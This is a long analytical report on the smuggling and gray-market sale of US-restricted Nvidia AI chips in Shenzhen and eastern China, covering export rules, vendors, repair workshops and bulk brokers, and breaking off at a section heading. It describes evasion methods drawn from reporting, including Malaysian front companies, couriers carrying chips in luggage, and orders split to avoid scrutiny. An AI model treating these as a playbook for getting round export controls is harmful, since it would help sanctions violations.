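# The gray market for smuggled AI chips in Shenzhen and eastern China

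## Restricted AI chips, the export rules and what counts as smuggling

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most capable AI chips to China, and a trade in smuggled chips has developed to evade that requirement. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for such chips, designed nearly all the smuggled hardware. The trade is most visible in Shenzhen, the southern Chinese city bordering Hong Kong, where vendors in and around the electronics markets sell restricted chips over the counter and online. Brokers and distributors there and in the eastern provinces arrange larger orders, sometimes for hundreds of complete servers. Their customers want the chips to train and run AI models, and Chinese substitutes from Huawei and others have not met the demand.

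"Banned", "smuggled" and "black market" mean different things, though news coverage tends to use them interchangeably. A restricted chip on open sale in Shenzhen may not have been smuggled, and a courier who smuggles one may not have broken the law of the country it left. Which terms apply depends on the goods and the dates involved.

### The goods

A graphics processing unit (GPU) does a very large number of simple calculations at once, which suits both video games and AI. Nvidia's GPUs are sold as single cards, as baseboards and in complete servers. A single card fits a slot in an ordinary server or desktop computer, and a traveller can carry it in a backpack. A baseboard is a large circuit board that holds up to eight chips and the fast links between them, so that they can work on one model together. The buyer has to add processors, memory, power and cooling. A complete AI server has all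 of these in one chassis, usually with eight chips, and weighs well over 100 kilograms. Nvidia sells its own servers under the name DGX, and firms such as Supermicro and Dell build others around Nvidia's parts.

The form of the hardware matters to smugglers because routes differ in what they can carry. TechSpot's *Nvidia chip smugglers are now buying in Europe* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times investigation, reports that the older routes through Southeast Asia could take large training servers, while the newer ones through Europe mostly carry individual chips that buyers must build into working systems in China. The licence requirement covers both forms. Nvidia's stock-exchange filing of August 2022, reproduced in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022), lists the chips and DGX "or any other systems" that contain them.

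Seven models come up again and again.

| Model | What it is | Lawful route into China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia's main data-centre chip of 2020, with about a third of an H100's computing capacity | Unrestricted until August 2022 |
| H100 | The A100's successor, and the usual unit for adding up AI computing capacity | Licence required since before its launch |
| H200 | An H100 with more and faster memory | Licences open to case-by-case review since January 2026 |
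| H20 | A much slower chip, designed for China to fit the US limits of 2023 | No licence needed until April 2025; licences promised from July 2025 |
| B200 | A chip of the next generation, Blackwell, worth about two and a half H100s | None |
| B300 | An upgraded B200 with more memory | None |
| RTX 5090 | A high-end gaming card of 2025 that can also run AI models | None |

The ratios for the A100 and B200 follow from the case tables in *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of the smuggling trade by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Epoch AI compares chips by how many 8-bit operations they perform per second. This is a reasonable measure of raw capacity, but it ignores memory, which is the H200's only advantage over the H100.

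### How the rules changed

The restrictions began on 26 August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China (including Hong Kong) or Russia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a general rule on 7 October 2022 (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). BIS reviewed applications to export the covered chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it refused them unless there was a particular reason not to.

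Nvidia responded by modifying its chips to fit under the limits. BIS then lowered the limits in a package of rules dated 17 October 2023. The chip rules took effect on 17 November, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's trade-law note *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. The package also introduced a licence requirement based on ownership as well as location, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence just as its parent does. Nvidia's next attempt at a compliant chip was the H20.

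The H20, introduced in 2024, was the lawful option for little more than a year, and by Epoch AI's figures China imported almost $18 billion worth in that time. Washington then closed that route too by requiring a licence. The government told Nvidia of the requirement on 9 April 2025 and said on 14 April that it would last indefinitely, as MLex's *Nvidia faces license requirement as US restricts H20 chip sales to China* (2025) reports from another company filing. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. In July the Trump administration reversed itself and promised licences in return for 15% of the revenue. Kahn's *China says Nvidia violated antitrust laws as it ratchets up pressure* (2025) covers both the restriction and the reversal.

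After Washington relented on H20 exports, the Chinese government restricted imports of the chip, according to Epoch AI. In September 2025 China's market regulator made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken conditions attached to a 2020 acquisition. Kahn also reports a recent order that publicly owned data centres buy more than half their chips from domestic makers. Beijing wanted the computing power and complained about the American limits, but it also wanted Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers to have customers.

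The next opening was for licensed sales of the H200. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), President Trump announced the decision on 8 December 2025, and BIS announced the rule on 13 January 2026. The rule took effect two days later. TechSpot incorrectly dates the start of these sales to early 2023, almost three years too early and before the H200 existed as a product.

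The text of that rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two ceilings. One is a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The other is a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 21,000, where TPP is roughly a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores a little under 16,000. A B200 scores more than twice that, so the rule leaves it where it was. Applicants must also meet conditions:

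- total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States;
- exports may not delay any American order;
- the Chinese recipient must screen its own remote users;
- an independent laboratory in the United States must test the shipment before export.

The last condition may also make the chips subject to an import duty. According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, Trump had said that the government would take 25% of these sales. On 14 January he imposed a 25% duty on imported chips in about the same performance range, unless they help build up the American technology industry. Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, so sending them to an American laboratory on the way to China means importing them into the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department revises license review policy* (2026) concludes that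 the duty would presumably apply to them.

While direct sales became easier on paper, the rules for third countries grew stricter. There had been some doubt about the ownership rule of 2023, because BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a later, worldwide scheme known as the AI Diffusion Rule. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that the 2023 requirement had applied all along, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). ("D:5" is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China.)

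The larger change took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also sets the first limits on renting computing power to Chinese firms. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story, connects the timing to reports that the Commerce Department had knowingly ignored smuggling. Trump was then on his way to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

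### Licensed chips that did not arrive

The export rules allowed H200 sales to China from January 2026. But on 24 February David Peters, the Commerce Department official in charge of export enforcement, told a congressional committee that Nvidia had not sold any there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

A lack of approvals does not explain the whole shortfall. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), a press release of 19 November, reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number, which includes chips from both Nvidia and its rival AMD.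 BIS cleared 150,000 for the internet company Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba.

Very few of the approved chips seem to have shipped. The licences date from December 2025 to May 2026, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the committee's records mark them "Approved, not shipped". TechSpot, drawing on the Financial Times, interprets the documents as showing that most of the approved chips never left. Some deliveries may have followed after the records were made, but nothing in these accounts suggests large ones.

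Beijing's resistance is the best-supported explanation. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, relayed a remark by the White House adviser David Sacks, on the day BIS announced the rule, that China was "rejecting" the H200. TechSpot reports that the Chinese government restricted imports and pressed technology groups to buy domestic chips, although ByteDance, Alibaba and others had been leading prospective buyers. US rules also allow Nvidia to sell China the RTX Pro 5500, a Blackwell chip. One data-centre executive told the Financial Times that Chinese groups had ordered around two million and that Nvidia had warned them not to expect delivery.

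A licensed supply of several hundred thousand chips would have competed with the smugglers, and TechSpot attributes part of the smuggling to the lack of one. If Peters was right, an H200 on a Shenzhen price list before late February 2026 cannot have come from a licensed sale by Nvidia.

### Two definitions

In this report, **smuggling** means physically moving chips into mainland China without the licence that US export rules required at the time. The definition covers any number of chips and any method, whether or not the movement also broke another country's law.

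**Gray market** means the open sale in China, outside the maker's authorised channels, of chips that US rules bar from export there. This includes chips that require an export licence, if the ones on sale never met that requirement. Smuggling refers to how chips cross a border. Most gray-market chips were probably smuggled before they were sold, but the definition does not require it.

US export law counts Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes, so an unlicensed shipment to a Hong Kong warehouse is already a violation. Under the definition above, however, it becomes smuggling only when the goods go on to the mainland, because this report covers what reaches buyers in Shenzhen and eastern China, and some goods in Hong Kong may go elsewhere.

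### Why the same sale can be lawful and unlawful

US export controls continue to apply to an item after it leaves the United States. The statute behind them covers exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Transferring an A100 between two companies in Shenzhen can therefore require a US licence even if no American is involved. In practice, US authorities have little power over a shopkeeper in China, but they can prosecute people who come within reach of American courts and cut companies off from American suppliers.

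Chinese authorities have no duty to enforce the export rules, which is why vendors can advertise the chips. A Reuters review of procurement records, published in the South China Morning Post as *Tech war*, stated that the sale and purchase of the chips "are not illegal on the mainland", and Epoch AI takes the same view.

Both statements concern violations of American rules, but Chinese law defines smuggling differently. Under China's Customs Law, smuggling means evading customs supervision to avoid tax or a state ban or restriction on imports, regardless of whether the goods had an American licence. Most chips and computers normally enter China free of tariffs, but the importer owes 13% value-added tax. Article 153 of the Criminal Law makes it a crime to evade a "relatively large" amount of tax, and in 2014 China's highest court and procuratorate set the threshold at 100,000 yuan for an individual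 and 200,000 for a company. At 13%, an individual reaches it with undeclared goods worth about 770,000 yuan, or roughly $115,000. Smaller amounts bring administrative penalties.

An importer who declares a restricted GPU and pays the tax breaks US law but generally not Chinese law, while one who hides it breaks both. A vendor can also break Chinese law, since Article 155 treats buying a large enough quantity of contraband directly from the smuggler as smuggling. Reuters' statement therefore holds for the ordinary sale of a chip, but not for every step by which the chip reached the shop. If Beijing's limits on the H20 and H200 have the force of a formal import restriction, hiding an H200 from customs breaches that restriction as well as the tax rules.

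The countries that chips pass through on their way to China have different rules. Singapore's government has said it has no obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export measures. In February 2025, its prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use servers thought to contain Nvidia chips. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring its own permit to export or transship American AI chips. The same shipment of servers might therefore be legal to forward from one port but an offence to forward from another, depending on the paperwork.

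### Hard cases

**Stock from before a ban.** A Reuters review found that Chinese public bodies, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Hubei Earthquake Administration, had obtained servers with restricted Nvidia chips through tenders fulfilled between 20 November 2023 and 28 February 2024. The eleven sellers were little-known retailers. Reuters could not establish whether they had sold stock imported before the rules tightened that November, and Nvidia said the tenders specified products that had been widely available earlier. If Nvidia was right, the chips were not smuggled, because they did not need a licence when they crossed the border, but their sale by unauthorised retailers was still part of the gray market.

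The same doubt applies to more recent evidence. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by C4ADS, a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, counted at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million, in university and research-institute contracts between July 2025 and January 2026. One contract was for four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. An A100 could have entered China legally in 2021 and been in use or storage there since. US rules barred the B200 from China from the day it came out, so a photograph of one in Shenzhen is much better evidence of smuggling than a contract for an A100.

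**A chip in a suitcase.** A traveller who buys an A100 in Singapore and flies to China with it is reexporting the card, which requires a US licence. Without one, this is smuggling, however small the quantity. Epoch AI lists a similarly small case involving a college student with six A100s. Until November 2026, the original shipment from the United States to a Singaporean shop would usually have been lawful, and the violation would have begun at the airport. Singapore may not object. Whether China does depends on whether the traveller declares the card at customs, since its price is far above the tax-free allowance of a few thousand yuan for personal belongings. Declaring it and paying the tax would satisfy China, but the reexport would still violate US rules.

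Thousands of H200s may have reached China before December 2025, and the January 2026 rule does not legalise them. It offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, and keeps the presumption of denial for reexports and for transfers within China. An H200 that a broker sends from Malaysia today is therefore treated the same as one sent in 2024. Whether a chip counts as smuggled depends on its licence and the date it crossed the border. An H20 that arrived in March 2025 was legal, but an identical one shipped without a licence that May was smuggled. Chips can also reach the gray market without being smuggled. For example, an approved Chinese buyer could resell its licensed H200s through a Shenzhen vendor, which would probably breach the licence.

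**Chips rented abroad.** A Chinese company can also train its models on chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing any. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Buying the chips for a Chinese-owned subsidiary in Malaysia has required a licence since November 2023, but renting the same chips from a Malaysian owner generally did not require one.

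The November 2026 rule narrows that gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, or roughly 760 H100s. Data centres already above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue, with an exception for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Morrison Foerster warns that BIS also makes "contestable" assertions about whether earlier rentals were legal, which may lead to litigation over arrangements that most of the industry had thought were allowed.

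Renting is still not smuggling. A data centre that ignores the new rule would violate US export controls, but the chips would remain in Malaysia. Epoch AI leaves rented capacity out of its estimate for the same reason. If the owner sends the servers to Shenzhen without a licence, they become smuggled goods once they enter the mainland.

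## Shenzhen's chip vendors: shops, online sellers and repair workshops

A **vendor** is a business in China that offers restricted chips or servers from a shop, a website or a chat group. A vendor's offer is open to anyone who asks, whereas a broker arranges a particular deal. Vendors need not hold stock, and many order from a supplier only after a customer commits. A shopkeeper who does this for 300 chips is also acting as a broker, and reporters have not always distinguished between the two.

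The best-known vendors work in Huaqiangbei, a district of Shenzhen that the South China Morning Post describes as the world's biggest wholesale electronics marketplace. One of its main buildings is SEG Plaza, a skyscraper where shops on the first ten floors sell everything from camera parts to drones. Vendors in the district routinely sell graphics cards for gamers, and they hoarded them before one round of tighter US rules. A trade in AI chips could therefore start with existing shops, customers and suppliers.

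Much of the selling happens online. Reuters' *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips* (2023) describes an electronics procurement website that listed about 40 A100 sellers, most of them in Huaqiangbei. Reuters also found A100s on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and on the social networks Xiaohongshu and Douyin, which resemble Instagram and TikTok. According to Lim's *Thriving underground market for high-end chips in China after US export ban* (2023), small quantities of H100s had reportedly appeared on Chinese e-commerce sites by July of that year. Later sellers also used industry chat groups, online yellow pages for electronics suppliers and the second-hand site Idle Fish.

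### Reuters and Nikkei Asia at the market

When Reuters visited SEG Plaza in June 2023, the shops did not advertise A100s, but two vendors told reporters who asked discreetly in person that they could provide small numbers. Reuters spoke to ten vendors in all, in Hong Kong and on the mainland, and they described A100s as easy to get in small batches. Only one of the ten could get H100s, which had been on the market since March.

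The mainland vendors said their chips came mainly from surplus stock that reached the market after Nvidia had shipped large quantities to big American firms, or from imports through companies registered in places such as India, Taiwan and Singapore. These sources yielded only handfuls of chips, which are enough to run demanding tasks or improve an existing model. A model similar to OpenAI's GPT would have needed more than 30,000 A100s, according to an estimate from the research firm TrendForce quoted by Reuters. Reuters could not estimate the total flow of chips.

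When Reuters went back in December, both vendors had gone. Baptista, Potkin and Cherney (2024), in *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers*, report that other sellers said they did not know why, and that Reuters could not find out either. The vendors may have feared attention after the United States tightened its rules in November, or they may have left for the ordinary reasons that market stalls change hands. Two departures are too few to show much about a district this size.

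The trade had not stopped. Nikkei Asia's *Nvidia chip prices soar in Asia*, first published in February 2024, describes a visit to Huaqiangbei, where five vendors said they sold items on the US control list. Some shops displayed empty boxes for the RTX 4090, a gaming card that the October 2023 rules had restricted. One vendor said that the trade in advanced chips had gone "further underground" since those rules. He had no stock, so a count of the chips on display would have missed him, but he could get some within days through a purchasing agent or shell companies overseas.

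### The Wall Street Journal's 25 sellers

In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal's *Underground Network* reported that more than 70 distributors were openly advertising restricted Nvidia chips online. The newspaper reached 25 of them directly. Many of the sellers it verified said they could supply dozens of high-end chips a month, and most took preorders. Some sold complete servers with eight chips each.

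The figure of 70 covers China as a whole. Many of the distributors had physical outlets, in Beijing as well as Shenzhen. One Beijing distributor said he had received a shipment of several dozen chips every month for the past few months.

The Journal judged that these merchants could supply a start-up or a research institute but could not meet the needs of even one large technology company. Its account of where loose chips come from fits what vendors had told Reuters a year earlier. Nvidia ships its data-centre chips to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro rather than selling them one at a time. The server makers often order more than they need in case demand jumps or manufacturing problems arise.

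### Six chips in a suitcase, sixty in the customs filings

The Journal also traced how a few of these chips travelled. In autumn 2023 a 26-year-old Chinese student in Singapore flew home for a holiday with six advanced Nvidia chips among his clothes and shoes. A college acquaintance had asked him to carry them. Each was about the size of a Nintendo Switch console, and he got through the airport without trouble. He received $100 per chip, less than half a percent of what Chinese resellers were asking for an A100, and told the newspaper he would do it again.

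The Journal does not name the model he carried. Epoch AI lists the six chips as A100s in one case table and as H100s in another, but in both it puts their combined capacity at 1.9 H100-equivalents, which fits A100s.

The chips had come from a broker in Singapore who goes by "Brother Jiang" and is well known to chip distributors and buyers in the region. Jiang told the Journal that he had worked in cloud computing and chips for more than a decade and found chips and servers through contacts at distributors and system integrators in Southeast Asia. His clients included AI companies, research institutions and chip resellers, some of which bought through entities in Singapore, Malaysia, Vietnam or Taiwan. He also arranged transport, whether by a traveller with a suitcase or by a conventional shipment with customs documents. He avoided big orders because they "would be too conspicuous".

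Conventional freight can carry more GPUs than a suitcase. In March 2024 a merchant in Shenzhen received 20 Nvidia GPUs from Singapore and another 40 from an exporter in Taiwan, according to customs filings that the Journal saw. Together, the two shipments held ten times as many GPUs as the student's suitcase. The filings are good evidence that 60 Nvidia GPUs reached Shenzhen, but they did not give the chip models. The only evidence that the GPUs were restricted is the word of the merchant, who was selling them and told the newspaper that they were A100s.

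Neither case involves a large organisation. A vendor who sells a few dozen chips a month could restock with one or two shipments like the merchant's, but would find it hard to restock through students alone.

### The New York Times and larger orders

A month after the Journal's article, the New York Times reported much larger orders. *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, by Swanson and Fu, quotes one vendor in the Shenzhen market who could order chips for delivery and another who said companies came to him for 200 or 300 at a time. A third business owner described moving servers with more than 2,000 chips from Hong Kong to the mainland, a $103 million deal better classed as part of the brokers' trade.

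Swanson told the American radio programme Marketplace, in the interview *Inside China's "superchip" black market*, that on a short visit to Shenzhen she met "quite a few vendors" who said they delivered regularly.

The number of vendors the Times found is less clear. Epoch AI says it found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and interviewed 11. The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*, a summary of the same investigation, mentions only "dozens of suppliers in Shenzhen". The two are compatible, but "dozens" is the safer figure. The Times also conducted more than 85 interviews with current and former US officials, executives and industry analysts, but these covered a much wider subject than the market stalls.

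Orders of 200 or 300 chips seem inconsistent with the dozens a month that the Journal's sellers had. The two articles appeared within weeks of each other, so growth cannot explain the difference. The figures more likely refer to different things. The Times' vendor described what customers asked for, without saying how often such orders came or how much of each he filled, while the Journal's sellers described their usual supply. Vendors also vary in size, and a reporter looking for evidence of volume will tend to quote the larger ones.

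### Gamers Nexus buys a card

*THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) is an investigation by Gamers Nexus, an American outlet that reviews computer hardware, mostly for a YouTube audience. Its host, Steve Burke, led the investigation, and his team published it as a video of about three and a half hours in August 2025 and as an article that December. According to the project's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, the team spent three weeks in Shenzhen, Huizhou, Zhengzhou, Hong Kong, Taipei and Kaohsiung, meeting suppliers, fixers, middlemen, users and repairers.

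The team found its sources by referral. Each person it interviewed led to at least one other, until the chain ran from users in China back to a smuggler in the western United States. This method works well for showing how the people in a trade are connected, but not for counting vendors, because it reaches people who know one another and will talk on camera. Several interviewees answered the same question with the Chinese idiom "open one eye, close one eye", meaning that someone was choosing not to notice.

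Burke's team also bought a smuggled GPU, an RTX 5090, which he carried out of a Shenzhen middleman's office. Unlike an A100, it cannot have been old stock from before a ban. The purchase shows that a foreign visitor could buy a restricted card in Shenzhen, but because the RTX 5090 is a gaming card, it doesn't show whether he could have bought a B200 as easily.

Other reporting suggests that vendors had moved on to the newest data-centre hardware by then. Arpu's *US Export Controls Fail to Stop Flow of Nvidia AI Chips*, which summarises reporting from 2025, describes an order placed with a Shenzhen vendor, James Luo, for more than a dozen servers with Blackwell chips.

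The Washington Post reported in November 2026 that sellers at Huaqiangbei were still offering restricted Nvidia chips alongside smartwatches and drones, according to Political Wire's *Top Nvidia Chips Are Still Being Sold in China* (2026). The market was a few miles from the villa where Trump had met Xi the week before. In *NEW*, a newsletter article on the Post's report, Shalev (2026) relays a claim by a vendor named Cheng that Russians and Iranians had been buying from him for four or five years. If so, some of what Shenzhen's vendors sell leaves China again. The only evidence for this is Cheng's word, and four or five years would date his first sales to these buyers to the start of the chip controls or earlier, so he may have meant other goods.

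### What a vendor supplies

Some merchants kept up to a few dozen chips in stock in 2024 and took preorders for larger quantities, according to the Journal, which gives the fullest description of what buyers got that year. The merchants said the chips came in their original wholesale packaging, which would suggest they were new and came from a distributor or server maker, not from old machines.

Testing is harder to document at the vendor's counter than elsewhere in the supply chain. The American smuggler whom Gamers Nexus calls "The Plug" kept a GPU-testing rig in a Toyota Prius and drove it around several western states. In China, the best-documented testing happens in repair workshops.

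Nvidia's support is the most important thing a vendor cannot supply. Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces chips that prove defective during its warranty, normally three years, but it cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China. In 2023 Ivan Lau, a co-founder of the Hong Kong start-up Pantheon Lab, was trying to buy two to four A100s. His two vendors "told us straight up that there will be no warranty or support", he told Reuters.

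A year later some of the Journal's sellers offered a three-year warranty, as long as Nvidia's, that covered repairs and replacements. Buyers still worried, with some reason. A three-year warranty is worth little from a vendor who may leave within six months, as the two at SEG Plaza did, and a buyer with a broken chip was unlikely to get help from Nvidia. The warranty also depends on someone in China being able to repair the chip.

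### The repair workshops

BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story from that July, describes around a dozen small companies that repaired advanced Nvidia chips. The count comes from two of those companies, both in Shenzhen, which said they mostly fixed H100s, along with A100s and others.

The larger of the two repair firms had repaired gaming cards for 15 years when it began repairing AI chips in late 2024. Business was good enough that its owners set up a separate company, which now handles up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month. Its advertising shows a room with space for 256 servers, where staff recreate a customer's data centre to test repaired chips. The other firm switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them in 2025 and can handle up to 200 a month.

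Their work includes testing software, repairing fans, finding and fixing faults in circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts. The larger firm charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU, depending on the fault. The other charges about 10% of the original selling price. For an H100 at around $25,000, that would be $2,500, which is within the larger firm's range.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how many chips are in use. Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. If failures are spread evenly over time, between one in 60 and one in 24 of the chips in use will need repair each month, so a steady 500 repairs a month would correspond to 12,000 to 30,000 working chips. Adding the other firm's 200 repairs raises the range to about 17,000 to 42,000, and these are only two of a dozen firms.

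The estimate could be too high or too low. "Up to 500" is a maximum, and a firm seeking customers has reason to quote its best month. Chips that run around the clock may fail several times, so 500 repairs may involve fewer than 500 chips. The total also includes A100s that entered China lawfully before August 2022. On the other hand, owners presumably scrap some broken chips or leave them idle, and H100s bought in 2024 had not reached the usual age for repair by mid-2025.

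The H100s matter most because Nvidia never officially shipped the model to China, so one under repair in Shenzhen was probably smuggled. If H100s make up most of the two firms' repairs and both firms work near capacity, the low end of the range implies that more than 8,000 are in use. This estimate is rough, but it comes from businesses that make money from chips already in China, so it does not depend on what chip sellers say they can get.

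An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and support is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The repair trade is evidence against this, since customers who pay $2,000 to have a chip repaired evidently find it worth running even without support from Nvidia's engineers.

Other workshops rebuild cards instead of restoring them. TrendForce reports that workers at one factory took apart more than 4,000 Nvidia gaming cards in December 2023, over four times the November figure, and mounted the core components on new circuit boards. The rebuilt cards went mainly to listed companies and small AI laboratories. Gamers Nexus met repairers who salvaged the silicon from dead restricted cards and built new cards with more memory than Nvidia's versions. More memory lets a card hold a larger AI model, and an RTX 4090 rebuilt this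 way has 48 gigabytes, double the original. Gamers Nexus does not count these shops as part of the black market because their ordinary business is repairing boards, some of which happen to be restricted.

### What an advertisement proves

A seller who advertises an H100 may not have one. Vendors who source chips to order advertise ones they expect to find, and a scammer's listing would look the same. The chip may also differ from its description. In 2023, some vendors warned Reuters that sellers commonly passed off refurbished chips as A100s.

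Selling refurbished chips as new is a more plausible fraud than selling counterfeits. The Journal considered counterfeits nearly impossible to make, and experts told Swanson that faking such advanced products at this scale would be very difficult. A buyer who runs a demanding program on a supposed H100 will soon notice if it performs like an older model. The same test is much less useful for telling a new A100 from one that has been used heavily for three years, because both run the same calculations at about the same speed until the old one fails. Refurbished chips are still just as restricted as new ones.

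The newsrooms differed in how far they got beyond the sellers' own statements.

| Investigation | Other evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, June 2023 | A named Hong Kong economist whose university department had bought four A100s from local vendors | Small sales took place, at least in Hong Kong |
| The Wall Street Journal, July 2024 | Buyers who confirmed purchases; transaction records; customs filings; photographs | Some vendors delivered, and GPUs entered the mainland |
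| Swanson and Fu, August 2024 | Photographs and a supplier's message about one shipment; corporate and procurement records | One very large delivery was at least arranged, and state-affiliated bodies bought restricted chips |
| Gamers Nexus, August 2025 | Filmed interviews; a card that the team bought | A visitor could buy a restricted gaming card in Shenzhen |

The Journal's checks are the most convincing for the vendors as a group, because buyers have little reason to invent a purchase that might draw American attention. Photographs alone are weak evidence, since a seller can copy them from another listing. Public tenders provide a check that doesn't involve reporters. Baptista and colleagues counted only tenders with announced winners, and they explain that a Chinese state buyer must confirm that a supplier can fulfil a tender before announcing the winner. The little-known retailers that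 won presumably had the servers or a reliable way to get them.

Sellers' claims about stock deserve the most suspicion. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for restricted chips. Among listings that stated stock, the average was about 1,200 GPUs for servers and 400 for cards. CNAS put the total across the listings at around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, or about 760 per listing. As recently as that summer, the Journal's sellers had spoken of dozens of chips a month.

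CNAS itself calls the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Some of the sellers may have been much larger than the ones the Journal reached, and some were probably exaggerating to attract serious buyers. Double counting is also likely, because vendors without stock advertise what their suppliers hold, so one warehouse of servers could appear in several listings.

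## Brokers and bulk orders in Shenzhen and eastern China

An order as large as 300 servers usually goes through a broker or a distributor, because a vendor who finds a few dozen chips a month cannot fill it.

A **broker** matches a buyer with a supplier and arranges the purchase and transport, often without holding stock. A **distributor** buys finished servers in bulk and resells them inside China, either to the companies that will run them or to smaller distributors. The Wall Street Journal used "distributor" more loosely for 70 sellers that advertised to the public, which count as vendors here.

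Counts of online listings probably miss most bulk orders. CNAS thinks its own count did, because large buyers can get lower prices and more reliable delivery by negotiating directly with suppliers further up the supply chain. Evidence on these orders comes mainly from brokers' interviews with reporters, contracts reporters saw, and court files.

### The appliance company's 300 servers

The best-known bulk order appears in *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry*, which Qianer Liu wrote for the technology news site The Information in August 2024. Several months earlier, an electrical appliance company in eastern China had ordered 300 servers with eight H100s each, or 2,400 chips, for $120 million. The company went to a chip broker in Malaysia, who calls himself William, rather than to an authorised Nvidia distributor.

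William arranged the buyer's order and helped the buyer set up a front company in Malaysia. The arrangement passed an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, which was mandatory for an order of that size. Some weeks later, the servers were sent on to the buyer in China, according to CNAS's summary of the case.

Nvidia and the server seller both dealt with what looked like a Malaysian customer. CNAS notes that large orders often involve a three-way negotiation between the buyer, the server maker and Nvidia, so an order for 300 servers attracts attention that an order for three would not. This helps explain why Brother Jiang, the Singapore broker, avoided big orders, as he told the Journal.

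The US licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad took effect in November 2023. If the sale took place after that, as the dates suggest, the violation began while the servers were still in Malaysia.

The order was large enough to matter for AI development. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, modified H100s that Nvidia could sell to China until late 2023. The appliance company ordered more chips than DeepSeek used, and faster ones.

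The Information's evidence is stronger than a seller's word alone because Liu interviewed eight smugglers, several Nvidia employees and authorised distributors, and reviewed procurement documents. CNAS's summary does not link these sources to particular deals, so it is unclear how much of William's account the documents support. William's fee is also unknown.

A broker's main asset seems to be contacts. One smuggler told The Information that he obtained thousands of chips from companies such as Dell and Supermicro because of "strong personal relationships" with their sales representatives. Supermicro said in response to earlier smuggling reports that it follows all US export control requirements.

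### A similar order in court documents

A go-between in an American criminal case placed an order of the same size as William's. The Wire China, a business magazine, describes court documents about Hao Global, a Texas company run by a man named Hsu. In January 2025 Hsu ordered 300 baseboards from Lenovo for $55.6 million. They were to carry 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, for a total of 2,400 chips. The price was less than half of William's, but a baseboard is only part of a server, and Lenovo's price did not include any gray-market markup.

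According to the documents, the deposit came from a company called Fortune Global, which wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount. The deposit was less than 3% of the $55.6 million order, so Hsu could commit to the purchase with little or no money of his own.

Hsu and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three transactions, beginning with 32 baseboards, or 256 chips. Hsu falsely told Lenovo that the chips were for an AI company in Thailand. BIS agents detained the first shipment in Atlanta that February. Because shipments can be detained, the value of an order can be a poor guide to what arrives. Relying on a plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s from other Hao Global shipments as having reached China.

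### The $103 million shipment and "Mike"

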